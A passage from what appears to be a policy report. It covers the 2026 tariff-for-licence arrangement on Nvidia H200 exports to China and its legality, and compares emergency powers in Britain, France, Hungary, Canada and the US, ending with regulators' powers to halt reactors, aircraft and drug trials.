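His administration carried out the plan through two measures in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how they fit together. Trump first used Section 232 to put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips. A day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before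 they went to China.

Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips could have gone to China without entering the United States if testing were not required. Nvidia now imports them, pays the tariff, has them tested and exports them again. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, startups and most other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would apply to any chips except those on their way to another country.

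The export rule includes some safeguards. The laboratory checks that a chip does not exceed the permitted performance, and a company may not send China more than half the volume it has sold to American customers. But the laboratory could do the same test in Taiwan. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the 25 per cent without breaking the legal ban on licence fees.

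### What Nvidia sold and what the government may have collected

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing limited what they could import. In mid-July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the two companies were among the first to receive chips.

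Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. If the company paid the tariff on the full sale price of these chips, the government collected about $600 million. The true figure is probably lower, because the tariff applies to the declared import value, which may not include all of Nvidia's profit.

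These sales are hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The report relied on two unnamed people. For that many chips, $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each, but the same report implies that an H200 in a server cost well over $30,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Nvidia may have recorded most of the stockpile in another quarter, it may not yet have recorded it as sales to China, or the estimate may be too high. If all 600,000 chips passed through the United States, the tariff on them would have been several billion dollars.

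Chinese companies have shown more interest in chips below the control thresholds. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with Trump, had resigned the week before, and that the government had issued new export rules the day before Kress's statement. Huang has since returned as chief executive.

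### The bans on licence fees and export taxes

The 2018 Act states that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Several former officials cited this ban in August 2025, and it applied directly to the 15 per cent share. The H200 arrangement is harder to challenge because the government collects the money as a tariff under a separate law. Nobody pays the Commerce Department for a licence, and a chip made in the United States could go to China without incurring the tariff.

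Opponents can reply that "in connection with" covers more than a direct charge. The administration announced and implemented the payment and the permission together, for the same chips. Lawfare, a website on national security law, published an argument that the revenue conditions violate the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban, so it did not predict the outcome.

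The arrangement is also an awkward use of the Section 232 power to "adjust" imports. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depended too much on foreign chips. A tariff on chips that stay in the country only long enough to be tested does nothing to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. Trump's lawyers could answer that the tariff encourages Nvidia to make chips for China in American factories, and courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232.

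The constitutional objection comes from the Export Clause, which forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has extended this ban to charges closely tied to exporting, including taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes. It has allowed general taxes that exporters pay like everyone else, such as a tax on a company's net income. The government may also charge exporters for a service it provides, but a charge based on the value of the goods is less likely to count as a fee for service.

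The tariff works much like a tax on goods already on their way to China, because the export rule makes Nvidia bring the chips to the United States and nearly every chip that stays is exempt. The government can point out that it taxes the chips when they arrive, not when they leave, but this distinction would be convincing only if Nvidia had its own reasons for bringing them in. Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees, but it could not authorise an export tax.

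A court may never decide these questions. Nvidia could sue, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in January 2026, arguing that the payments were illegal, but they asked only to see company records. Lawfare's analysis suggests other possible plaintiffs, such as chipmakers that face more competition in China and American customers who have to wait longer for chips. They would have to show that the arrangement caused their losses, which is difficult because sales so far have been limited.

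### The affiliates rule

A company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign business owned 50 per cent or more by listed companies. The US Treasury had long treated the subsidiaries of sanctioned companies the same way, so the change had a clear enforcement purpose.

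On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and many other products. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some goods made outside China if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing cited the affiliates rule among its complaints, although it had probably begun drafting such detailed controls before the rule appeared. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

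Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended the October rare earth controls. China also promised to buy American soybeans, and Trump halved the tariff he had imposed on Chinese goods over fentanyl.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires. The notice gives the dates and the bureau's legal authority, but does not discuss whether listed companies still use subsidiaries to get around the controls. If the two governments do not agree on another extension, the rule will take effect again.

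The truce seems to have delayed ordinary listings too. By June 2026 a panel of officials had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held the additions back to avoid friction with Beijing. Such delays are hard for outsiders to detect because the government publishes a listing only when it takes effect.

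### China's own controls

China has used export controls in much the same way. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths. The truce left that requirement in place. Other measures remain suspended, but only for short periods.

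| Chinese measure | Imposed | Latest suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Restrictions on 11 US organisations on the "unreliable entity list" | April 2025 | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 |

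Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) both attribute the first two extensions to progress in trade talks held in September, not to any change in the danger the organisations were supposed to pose. The third extension, reported in People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), lasts 17 days longer than the truce. All three outlets are official Chinese media.

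On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. China has not publicly offered to trade these controls, but it could suspend them as it did the others. The United States had already applied export controls to AI models in June.

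### What a traded control is worth

Supporters of bargaining can point to concessions. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get enough rare earth magnets, and the July agreement on the H20 was meant to help restore the supply. According to AIwire (2025), supporters of the 15 per cent share also saw it as leverage that kept the most powerful chips out of China and let the government see what companies shipped.

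Huang argues that licensed sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas strict controls could give Huawei a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing restricted imports of the H200, which counts against Huang's argument because China was already trying to protect its own chipmakers when American chips were available.

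Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, objected in August 2025 that putting a price on security concerns makes American principles "negotiable for the right fee". If China expects Washington to trade away a control, it has less reason to change the behaviour that prompted it and more reason to create its own controls to bargain with. Allies may also become less cooperative. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking machines at American request, and their companies lost business. It is harder for Washington to ask for such sacrifices while it takes a share of Nvidia's sales.

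A control that a government could never lift would not work well either, since its target would gain nothing by complying. The value of lifting one depends on what the government receives in return. ZTE's new managers and monitors reduced the risk that the company would break the rules again, but soybean purchases do not reduce the risk from a Chinese company's hidden subsidiaries. Trading the affiliates rule for China's October rare earth controls also gained the United States little, because it mostly returned both countries to their positions of September 2025.

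Taking a share of sales also gives the government a reason to resolve doubts about a licence in the exporter's favour, since it earns money only if it approves the sale. Officials have to estimate how a product might help a foreign military and whether a ban would only push that country to develop its own version. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that they rarely have all the information they would like. The incentive to relax controls is the opposite of the one created by frozen property, which gives presidents a reason to keep sanctions in force. The sums in 2025 and 2026 were probably too small to have much effect on policy, and the trade truce and Nvidia's lobbying explain the decisions better, but a future president could charge more or apply the same method to more products.

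Members of both parties have objected. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican senator Tim Scott called placing profit ahead of national security "deeply disturbing", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had allowed it (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). One House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. A president could then no longer offer those chips in a trade deal on his own authority, though he could veto the bill.

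## Emergency powers that drifted in Britain, France and Hungary

American presidents have often used emergency powers against the wishes of Congress. In Britain, France and Hungary the government usually has a majority in parliament, so legislators are more likely to approve its actions than to resist them. Emergency powers drifted in all three countries, but much further in Hungary.

### Britain: freezing an Icelandic bank

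Ministers have never used Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make emergency regulations, but they have strong powers under other statutes. Parliament passed one of these, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September. Part 2 lets the Treasury freeze assets if it meets the two conditions in *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Section 4* (2001). The Treasury must reasonably believe that someone has harmed or is likely to harm the British economy, or has threatened or is likely to threaten the lives or property of people in Britain. The source of the harm or threat must also be a foreign government or someone who lives abroad.

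On 7 October 2008 the Icelandic authorities took control of Landsbanki, a failing bank where many British customers had savings in online accounts called Icesave. British ministers feared that Iceland would protect its own depositors first. The next morning the Treasury signed a freezing order at 10:00, brought it into force at 10:10 and presented it to Parliament at noon. HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) cites likely "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy" as the reason. The order froze an estimated £4 billion, according to the politics.co.uk report *Iceland bank freeze ‘used anti-terror laws’*.

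Iceland's prime minister warned that his country would look for "new friends" to lend it money. Tens of thousands of Icelanders signed a petition protesting that they were not terrorists, partly because the Treasury had listed Landsbanki on the same web page as al-Qaeda. But Lib Dem Voice's *First they came for the Icelanders* pointed out that the part of the 2001 Act on freezing orders never mentions terrorism. The economic ground for these orders was also older than the Act, which replaced a 1964 law that let the Treasury block some dealings in gold and securities for similar reasons.

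The Treasury therefore stayed within the Act's wording. Its use of the power drifted only from the Act's title and from how ministers had presented the Act in 2001, as a response to terrorism. Members of Parliament who voted for the Act had approved a power over foreign banks, whether or not they realised it.

The power also had limits that worked. A freezing order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after two years regardless. Both Houses approved the Landsbanki order on its twentieth day, according to WordDisk's *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, and the Treasury revoked it in June 2009. The Treasury has since used the power for a purpose closer to the Act's title. HM Treasury's *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018* (2018) cites a threat to life and names the two Russians whom a British inquiry found responsible for poisoning the former spy Alexander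 Litvinenko.

### Britain: watching a family over a school place

British newspapers often called the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) an anti-terror law too, especially when local councils used it. The Act set rules for covert surveillance by many public bodies. It is not a standing emergency power, since nobody has to declare a crisis to use it. Because it covered councils from the start, their surveillance was not in itself drift, but some councils used it for very minor matters.

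In early 2008 Poole Borough Council suspected that Jenny Paton had lied about her address to get her child into a popular primary school. For three weeks officials secretly followed the family and their car. They also examined the family's rubbish, according to Panopticon's *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority’s Use of RIPA*, a summary on a barristers' blog. Paton learned of the operation only when the council told her afterwards.

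She, her partner and their three children complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2010), which hears cases about surveillance by public bodies. It ruled that checking a school application was not a proper purpose under RIPA and that the surveillance was disproportionate in any case. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that the council apologised and stopped using RIPA for school places. But UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not stop other councils from spying on families for similar reasons.

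Complaints are a weak check on secret surveillance, because most people who are watched never find out. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which requires a magistrate to approve a council's surveillance before it begins. Since November 2012, the law has also limited this kind of surveillance by councils in England and Wales to offences punishable by six months or more in prison, with a few exceptions, such as selling alcohol to children.

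### France: house arrest during a climate summit

France's state of emergency comes from a law of 3 April 1955, passed during the Algerian war. It lets the government declare an emergency over a public calamity or an imminent danger from serious attacks on public order. The Conseil d'État (2015), the country's highest administrative court, notes that only a statute can extend the emergency beyond twelve days.

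François Hollande's government declared an emergency on 14 November 2015, the day after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within a week parliament extended it for three months, with the National Assembly voting 551 to 6 in favour. The law that extended it also made house arrest easier to order. Previously the interior minister had to show that a person's activities were dangerous. Now the minister needed only serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour threatened security and public order.

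On 25 November, shortly before the UN climate summit opened near Paris, the minister placed the activist Cédric Domenjoud under house arrest and gave his brother Joël a similar order. The European Court of Human Rights' *Arrêt Domenjoud c. France* (2024) describes both orders as intended to keep public order during the summit. Before the administrative court in Melun, the minister stated that he had confined 26 "radical" environmental activists. He argued that house arrests did not need the same kind of motive as the emergency itself.

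The Conseil d'État accepted that argument on 11 December. It held that the 1955 law did not require the threat a person posed to be linked to the danger that had led to the declaration. It also accepted that the terrorist threat was already stretching the police. This second point has some force, since a riot could draw officers away from preventing another attack. But the same reasoning would justify confining anyone whose behaviour might take up police time.

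The Conseil d'État sent the constitutional question to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews statutes. Ten days after the summit ended, the Council upheld the house arrest rules in *Decision no. 2015-527 QPC of 22 December 2015* (2015). It reasoned that keeping people at home for up to twelve hours a day restricts their movement but does not deprive them of liberty, so the constitution did not require an ordinary judge to supervise it. A commentary in a French law journal, *Quand la constitutionnalité jugée d’une loi ne convainc que mal* (2016), called the decision disappointing.

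The French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that he would let it end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. So at least some of the renewals responded to a real and continuing danger.

Long house arrests were harder to defend. In an Assemblée nationale document, deputies complained that some orders described criminal conduct, yet there was no sign of a prosecution. They took this to mean that officials had little more than suspicion. They also cited the Conseil d'État's December 2016 warning to the government that repeated extensions could make house arrests excessively long. When Parliament extended the state of emergency that month, it normally limited house arrests to twelve months.

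### France: from emergency to ordinary law

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after Emmanuel Macron signed a law that made versions of its main powers available without an emergency, some of them permanently. Officials could set up security zones around events, close places of worship and, with a judge's approval, search homes. The minister could also impose controls on individuals. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2017-691 QPC du 16 février 2018* (2018) examines these controls, under which a person may have to stay within a municipality and report to the police but does not have to stay at home.

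Under the new law, ministers could use these powers only to prevent terrorism, a limit that had not applied during the emergency. They could not have used it to confine the climate activists without evidence of a link to terrorism. The law's main powers were due to lapse at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

### Hungary: a pandemic emergency becomes a war emergency

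Hungary's constitution lets the government override acts of parliament by decree during a "state of danger". Viktor Orbán's government declared one over COVID-19 on 11 March 2020, ended it that June and declared another in November. Orbán's coalition held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution.

*Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) traces how Hungary's pandemic emergency turned into one about the war in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the government began issuing emergency decrees about refugees, fuel prices and grain exports, using the pandemic as the legal basis. It issued 44 emergency decrees in three months, at least two thirds of them clearly about the war. In May parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one the same day. It then carried 37 pandemic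 decrees over into the new emergency.

From November 2022 the government needed parliament's permission to extend the emergency, for up to 180 days at a time, and it always asked for the full 180. Horváth found that the last three authorising acts he examined were nearly identical and contained no explanation of why ordinary law could not deal with the effects of the war. Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, had not declared comparable emergencies.

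### What the Hungarian decrees did

Between March 2020 and the end of 2024 the government issued 1,081 emergency decrees, about a third of all its decrees. Of these, 455 departed from acts of parliament. Horváth found a published explanation for only ten, and identified at least a hundred whose connection to the declared emergency was hard to see. The table gives some of his examples.

| Date | What the decree did | Declared emergency |
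|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Created a special economic zone in Göd, where the local council opposed a Samsung investment | Pandemic |
| December 2020 | Let local councils permit the burning of garden waste | Pandemic |
| February 2022 | Restricted teachers' right to strike | Pandemic |
| January 2023 | Prevented the liberalisation of taxi fares in Budapest | War |
| April 2023 | Allowed public hearings without the public in the room | War |
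| May 2023 | Cut the tax on sightseeing bus services from 27 per cent to 5 | War |
| December 2023 | Let a Catholic diocese fell trees where it was building schools | War |

Some of these measures had an obvious political use. Residents had been protesting against planned battery factories, for example, when the government closed public hearings to them. In its official explanation of the strike decree, the government accused the teachers' unions of left-wing bias and did not say how limiting strikes would help against the virus.

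Most of the decrees were easier to defend. Many concerned the economy, and the emergency law allowed decrees to protect economic stability. The use of emergency decrees also rose and fell with the crises, from more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic to less than a fifth in late 2024. Horváth's figure of one hundred depends on his own judgement, though he did not try to compile a full list.

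Several cities run by opposition or independent mayors, including Budapest, were suing the government over a tax on local councils. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 the government cited the war to justify a decree ending the lawsuits. The court hearing Budapest's case objected that the decree violated judicial independence, and said it would ask both the Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice to review it.

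The Constitutional Court had been little help until then. In 2025 it considered 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the disputed rules were no longer in force. A government can therefore avoid a ruling by amending its decrees often.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

In October 2025 parliament extended the emergency past the election due the following April. A leader of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, warned in Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) that the government could change election rules by decree, though he did not expect drastic steps. Orbán lost the election on 12 April to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won enough seats to change the constitution.

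Magyar then asked Orbán's outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) explains that about 160 decrees were still in force and would have lapsed with it. The outgoing government declined. On 9 May, at its first sitting, the new parliament passed a law that turned the remaining decrees into statute. It skipped the normal procedure and voted 190 to 6, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The state of danger ended days later, but measures such as the fuel price cap stayed in force. Some of the converted measures have end dates, including most of the payment relief for farmers.

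A separate emergency over mass migration has been in force since 2016. It allows the police to send migrants back across the border fence without examining their cases. In September Magyar extended it to 31 December 2026, arguing in XpatLoop's *Migration State of Emergency in Hungary Extended until Year End* (2026) that "even the smallest legal change" could weaken Europe's borders. He wanted time to agree on a replacement with the EU, whose Court of Justice has been fining Hungary €1 million a day over its asylum rules. Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions for an emergency no longer existed and that parliament could change the rules by ordinary law. Magyar has the votes to pass such a law but chose to extend the emergency instead.

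### What a parliamentary majority changes

The five dimensions moved very differently in the three countries.

| Dimension | Britain | France | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Economic harm, already in the text | Little change | From a pandemic to a war abroad |
| Target | A foreign bank; a family applying for a school place | Climate activists | Teachers, taxi drivers, opposition-led cities |
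| Tool | Little change | House arrest on weaker grounds | From health measures to taxes and ending lawsuits |
| Duration | Little change | Nearly two years, then permanent powers | About six years, with one break |
| Purpose | From terrorism, as presented, to protecting savers; from crime to school admissions | From preventing attacks to policing a summit, then back to terrorism | General government |

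Orbán's two-thirds majority let his government renew the emergency and rewrite the constitutional rules for declaring one. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the requirement for parliament's authorisation "largely illusory" under such a majority.

France and Hungary required parliament to approve extensions of emergency powers, and both parliaments approved every extension the government requested. The ARTICLE ONE Act and similar American reforms would add the same kind of requirement, which may prove just as weak a check in the United States.

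Approval votes can still be useful when the government is sure to win them. In France they forced ministers to return with a new bill, which gave parliament a chance to limit house arrests. In Hungary the emergency was easy to end once Orbán had lost, because its expiry date let it lapse without a vote. But by then so many rules depended on the emergency that even its opponents asked for more time.

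## Emergency powers that stayed narrow, went unused or lapsed

Some emergency laws have not followed the Hungarian pattern. Britain's law has such strict limits that ministers avoided using it even in a pandemic. Canada's went unused for 34 years and was then invoked for nine days. For decades, regulators have shut reactors, grounded aircraft and stopped drug trials, nearly always for safety reasons. An American power over electricity supply had a similar record until 2025.

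### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Emergency regulations under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including change other Acts, but they can't conscript people or ban strikes. Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary and that the need is urgent. Each measure must also be proportionate to the part of the emergency it deals with. If an existing law could meet the need without risking serious delay, ministers must use it instead.

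Emergency regulations under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Parliament can amend or cancel the regulations at any time.

These time limits don't fully explain why nobody has used the power. The Emergency Powers Act 1920, which the 2004 Act replaced, had similar limits, and governments still declared emergencies under it twelve times, mostly over strikes. Unlike the 2004 Act, though, it did not require ministers to show that ordinary law was inadequate, a test that caused difficulty in 2020.

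The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) records ministers' reasons for not using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 against the virus. Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister, said the Act was meant for a "bolt from the blue", and the pandemic had developed gradually. Lord Bethell, a health minister, said the government would have faced a severe risk of losing in court. Ministers already had powers over infectious disease under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, so a challenger could have argued that they didn't need the 2004 Act. Two former senior judges, Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, agreed that this was a possible obstacle.

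Others suspected that ministers preferred the 1984 Act because it involved less scrutiny. Regulations under it have no fixed time limit, and Parliament cannot amend them. By spring 2021 ministers had issued more than 100 sets of COVID-19 regulations under that Act, 86 of them by an urgent procedure that brought them into force before Parliament had voted. A House of Commons committee was not convinced that the 2004 Act was unusable, and suggested that ministers could have used it as a stop-gap while MPs examined a new law properly.

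However, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness called monthly renewal "untenable" for the powers that Scotland and Northern Ireland needed. The Lords committee also accepted that Parliament would have had to examine many regulations in quick succession. Still, the 2004 Act's strict limits did little to protect people under lockdown, because ministers could use a law with weaker limits.

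The public inquiry into the pandemic recommended considering changes to the Act's tests and time limits to make it "more adaptable to pandemics". The UK government agreed to review the Act by March 2027, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026) invited comments until 5 October. If the tests and limits were loosened, ministers might use the Act more often, and its clean record would be a poor guide to how they would use it.

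### The Coronavirus Act and its expiry date

In March 2020 Parliament also passed the Coronavirus Act, in three sitting days. The Act suspended local elections, let retired nurses return to work and gave the government a legal basis for paying the wages of furloughed staff. Its temporary powers had a two-year limit, which ministers could extend by six months. Ministers had to report on the Act every two months, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.

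MPs renewed the UK's emergency Covid powers each time they voted on them. A committee later criticised these "take it or leave it" votes because MPs could not object to one power without rejecting the whole Act, according to Scottish Legal News' *Parliament not given enough of a say on Covid laws, conclude MPs*. Most of the temporary powers lapsed on 25 March 2022. The American COVID-19 emergency, which the president could renew without a vote, lasted another year.

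The Coronavirus Act's expiry date had limited effect because the power behind England's lockdowns came from the 1984 Act, which has no end date. The Coronavirus Act was also misused despite its short life. It let police detain people who might be infectious, but some officers used it against people who had merely broken lockdown rules. Prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under the Act in its first year and found that all of them were mistakes.

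### Canada: nine days in 2022

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to arrest hundreds of people without charge after separatists kidnapped two men in Quebec. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) explains that Parliament defined the new Act's terms narrowly to prevent such abuses.

The cabinet can declare a public order emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to Canada's security, as defined in the law on the country's intelligence service, and that existing laws cannot deal with the situation. The declaration expires after 30 days unless the government renews it, and either house of Parliament can end it sooner.

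Justin Trudeau's government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022 (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). Trucks had been blocking streets around Parliament in Ottawa since January, mostly in protest against COVID-19 restrictions, and other protesters had blocked border crossings. The government banned some public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze certain protesters' accounts. Police cleared central Ottawa the following weekend. Trudeau revoked the declaration on 23 February, after the House of Commons approved it but before the Senate voted.

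The Act requires an inquiry after every use. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led this one, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but added that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024, however, Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found that there was no national emergency. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026, holding that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security". They also found that the order to the banks had led to unreasonable searches, because it made banks disclose customers' property without a warrant.

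The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due as late as May 2027.

Lawfare published an argument that the appeal ruling makes Canada an exception to the spread of government by emergency. This is fair to the judges, since courts in common law countries have usually deferred to the executive, as *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, points out. Canadian judges also had a written definition of a security threat to apply, whereas IEEPA gives American judges only the words "unusual and extraordinary". But if the rulings stand, the Canadian government used the Act in a situation that Parliament had meant to exclude, so the trigger for using it drifted, though the duration did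 not. It's hard to know how much the Act helped keep the emergency short, because the blockades were over within a week.

### Wage and price controls, 1970 to 1974

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the US president control wages, prices and rents when he thought it appropriate, even without a crisis. The Democrats who controlled Congress passed it partly to embarrass Richard Nixon, who said he did not intend to use it.

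Nixon did so a year later, on 15 August 1971, when he froze most wages and prices for 90 days. He announced the freeze in the same televised speech as his import surcharge. Two new bodies, the Pay Board and the Price Commission, then ran a more flexible system of limits. Nixon ordered another price freeze in June 1973.

Congress had passed the Act for a short period and extended it several times, finally to 30 April 1974. By then businesses and unions both disliked the controls. Farmers had kept cattle off the market during the 1973 freeze, and consumer prices were rising by about 10 per cent a year despite the controls. Congress let the Act expire.

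The surcharge is a useful comparison because Nixon used both powers on the same day and for related economic reasons. The surcharge ended sooner, but the emergency declaration behind it stayed in force. After April 1974, a president who wanted to freeze wages had to ask Congress for a new law.

The expiry date was probably not the only reason for the difference. Price controls affect voters whenever they shop, but most Americans never notice a sanction on a foreign company. Congress also kept the controls it still wanted. Limits on oil prices continued under a separate law until 1981.

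### Orders to stop a reactor, an aircraft or a drug trial

The closest parallel to a power to halt AI training is a technical regulator's power to order a stop to one dangerous activity. Three American agencies have long had this power.

| | Nuclear reactors | Aircraft | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the health department |
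| On what evidence? | A violation, a hazard or other facts that justify changing or suspending a licence | An unsafe condition or an emergency affecting air safety | Grounds listed in FDA rules, such as an unreasonable and significant risk to patients |
| How does the order end? | The NRC approves a restart; the company can ask for a hearing | The FAA accepts a repair or lifts the order | The FDA accepts the company's answer, and must reply to a complete one within 30 days |
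| Any use for other ends? | No clear case | Disputed flight cuts in 2025 | Restrictions on sending cells to China in 2025 |

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 31 March it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the one reactor still running and keep both reactors closed until the NRC approved a restart. This was the first NRC shutdown to result from the behaviour of a plant's staff. The company replaced senior managers and retrained its operators, and the first of the two reactors restarted in April 1989.

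The order had no end date, so it could have lasted much longer than a 30-day emergency regulation. But the company had a strong reason to fix the problem, and the NRC gained nothing by keeping the plant closed.

The NRC's best-known failure to use this power had a different cause. Its inspector general concluded that the agency delayed closing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for inspection largely to reduce the cost to the owner. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the reactor in late 2001, but let the owner wait until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

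The FAA was also slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. China grounded the model the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March, but the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA did so on 13 March, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved changes to Boeing's flight-control software and new training for pilots.

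In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and then refused to let Boeing increase production. The production limit was a broader measure than the grounding, but its purpose was still safety.

The purpose of an FAA emergency order in November 2025 was less clear. Air traffic controllers were working without pay during a government shutdown, and the order reduced flights at 40 busy airports by up to 10 per cent. Some Democrats suspected the Trump administration of trying to force them to end the shutdown. But many controllers were absent, so there was a real safety argument, and the FAA removed the limits within days of the shutdown's end.

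Clinical holds are much more common than groundings. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days. The FDA can impose a hold during that time or later, for example if the doctors are unqualified or the company has supplied too little information about the risks. Under its rules, it cannot impose a hold on the grounds that a drug would be expensive.

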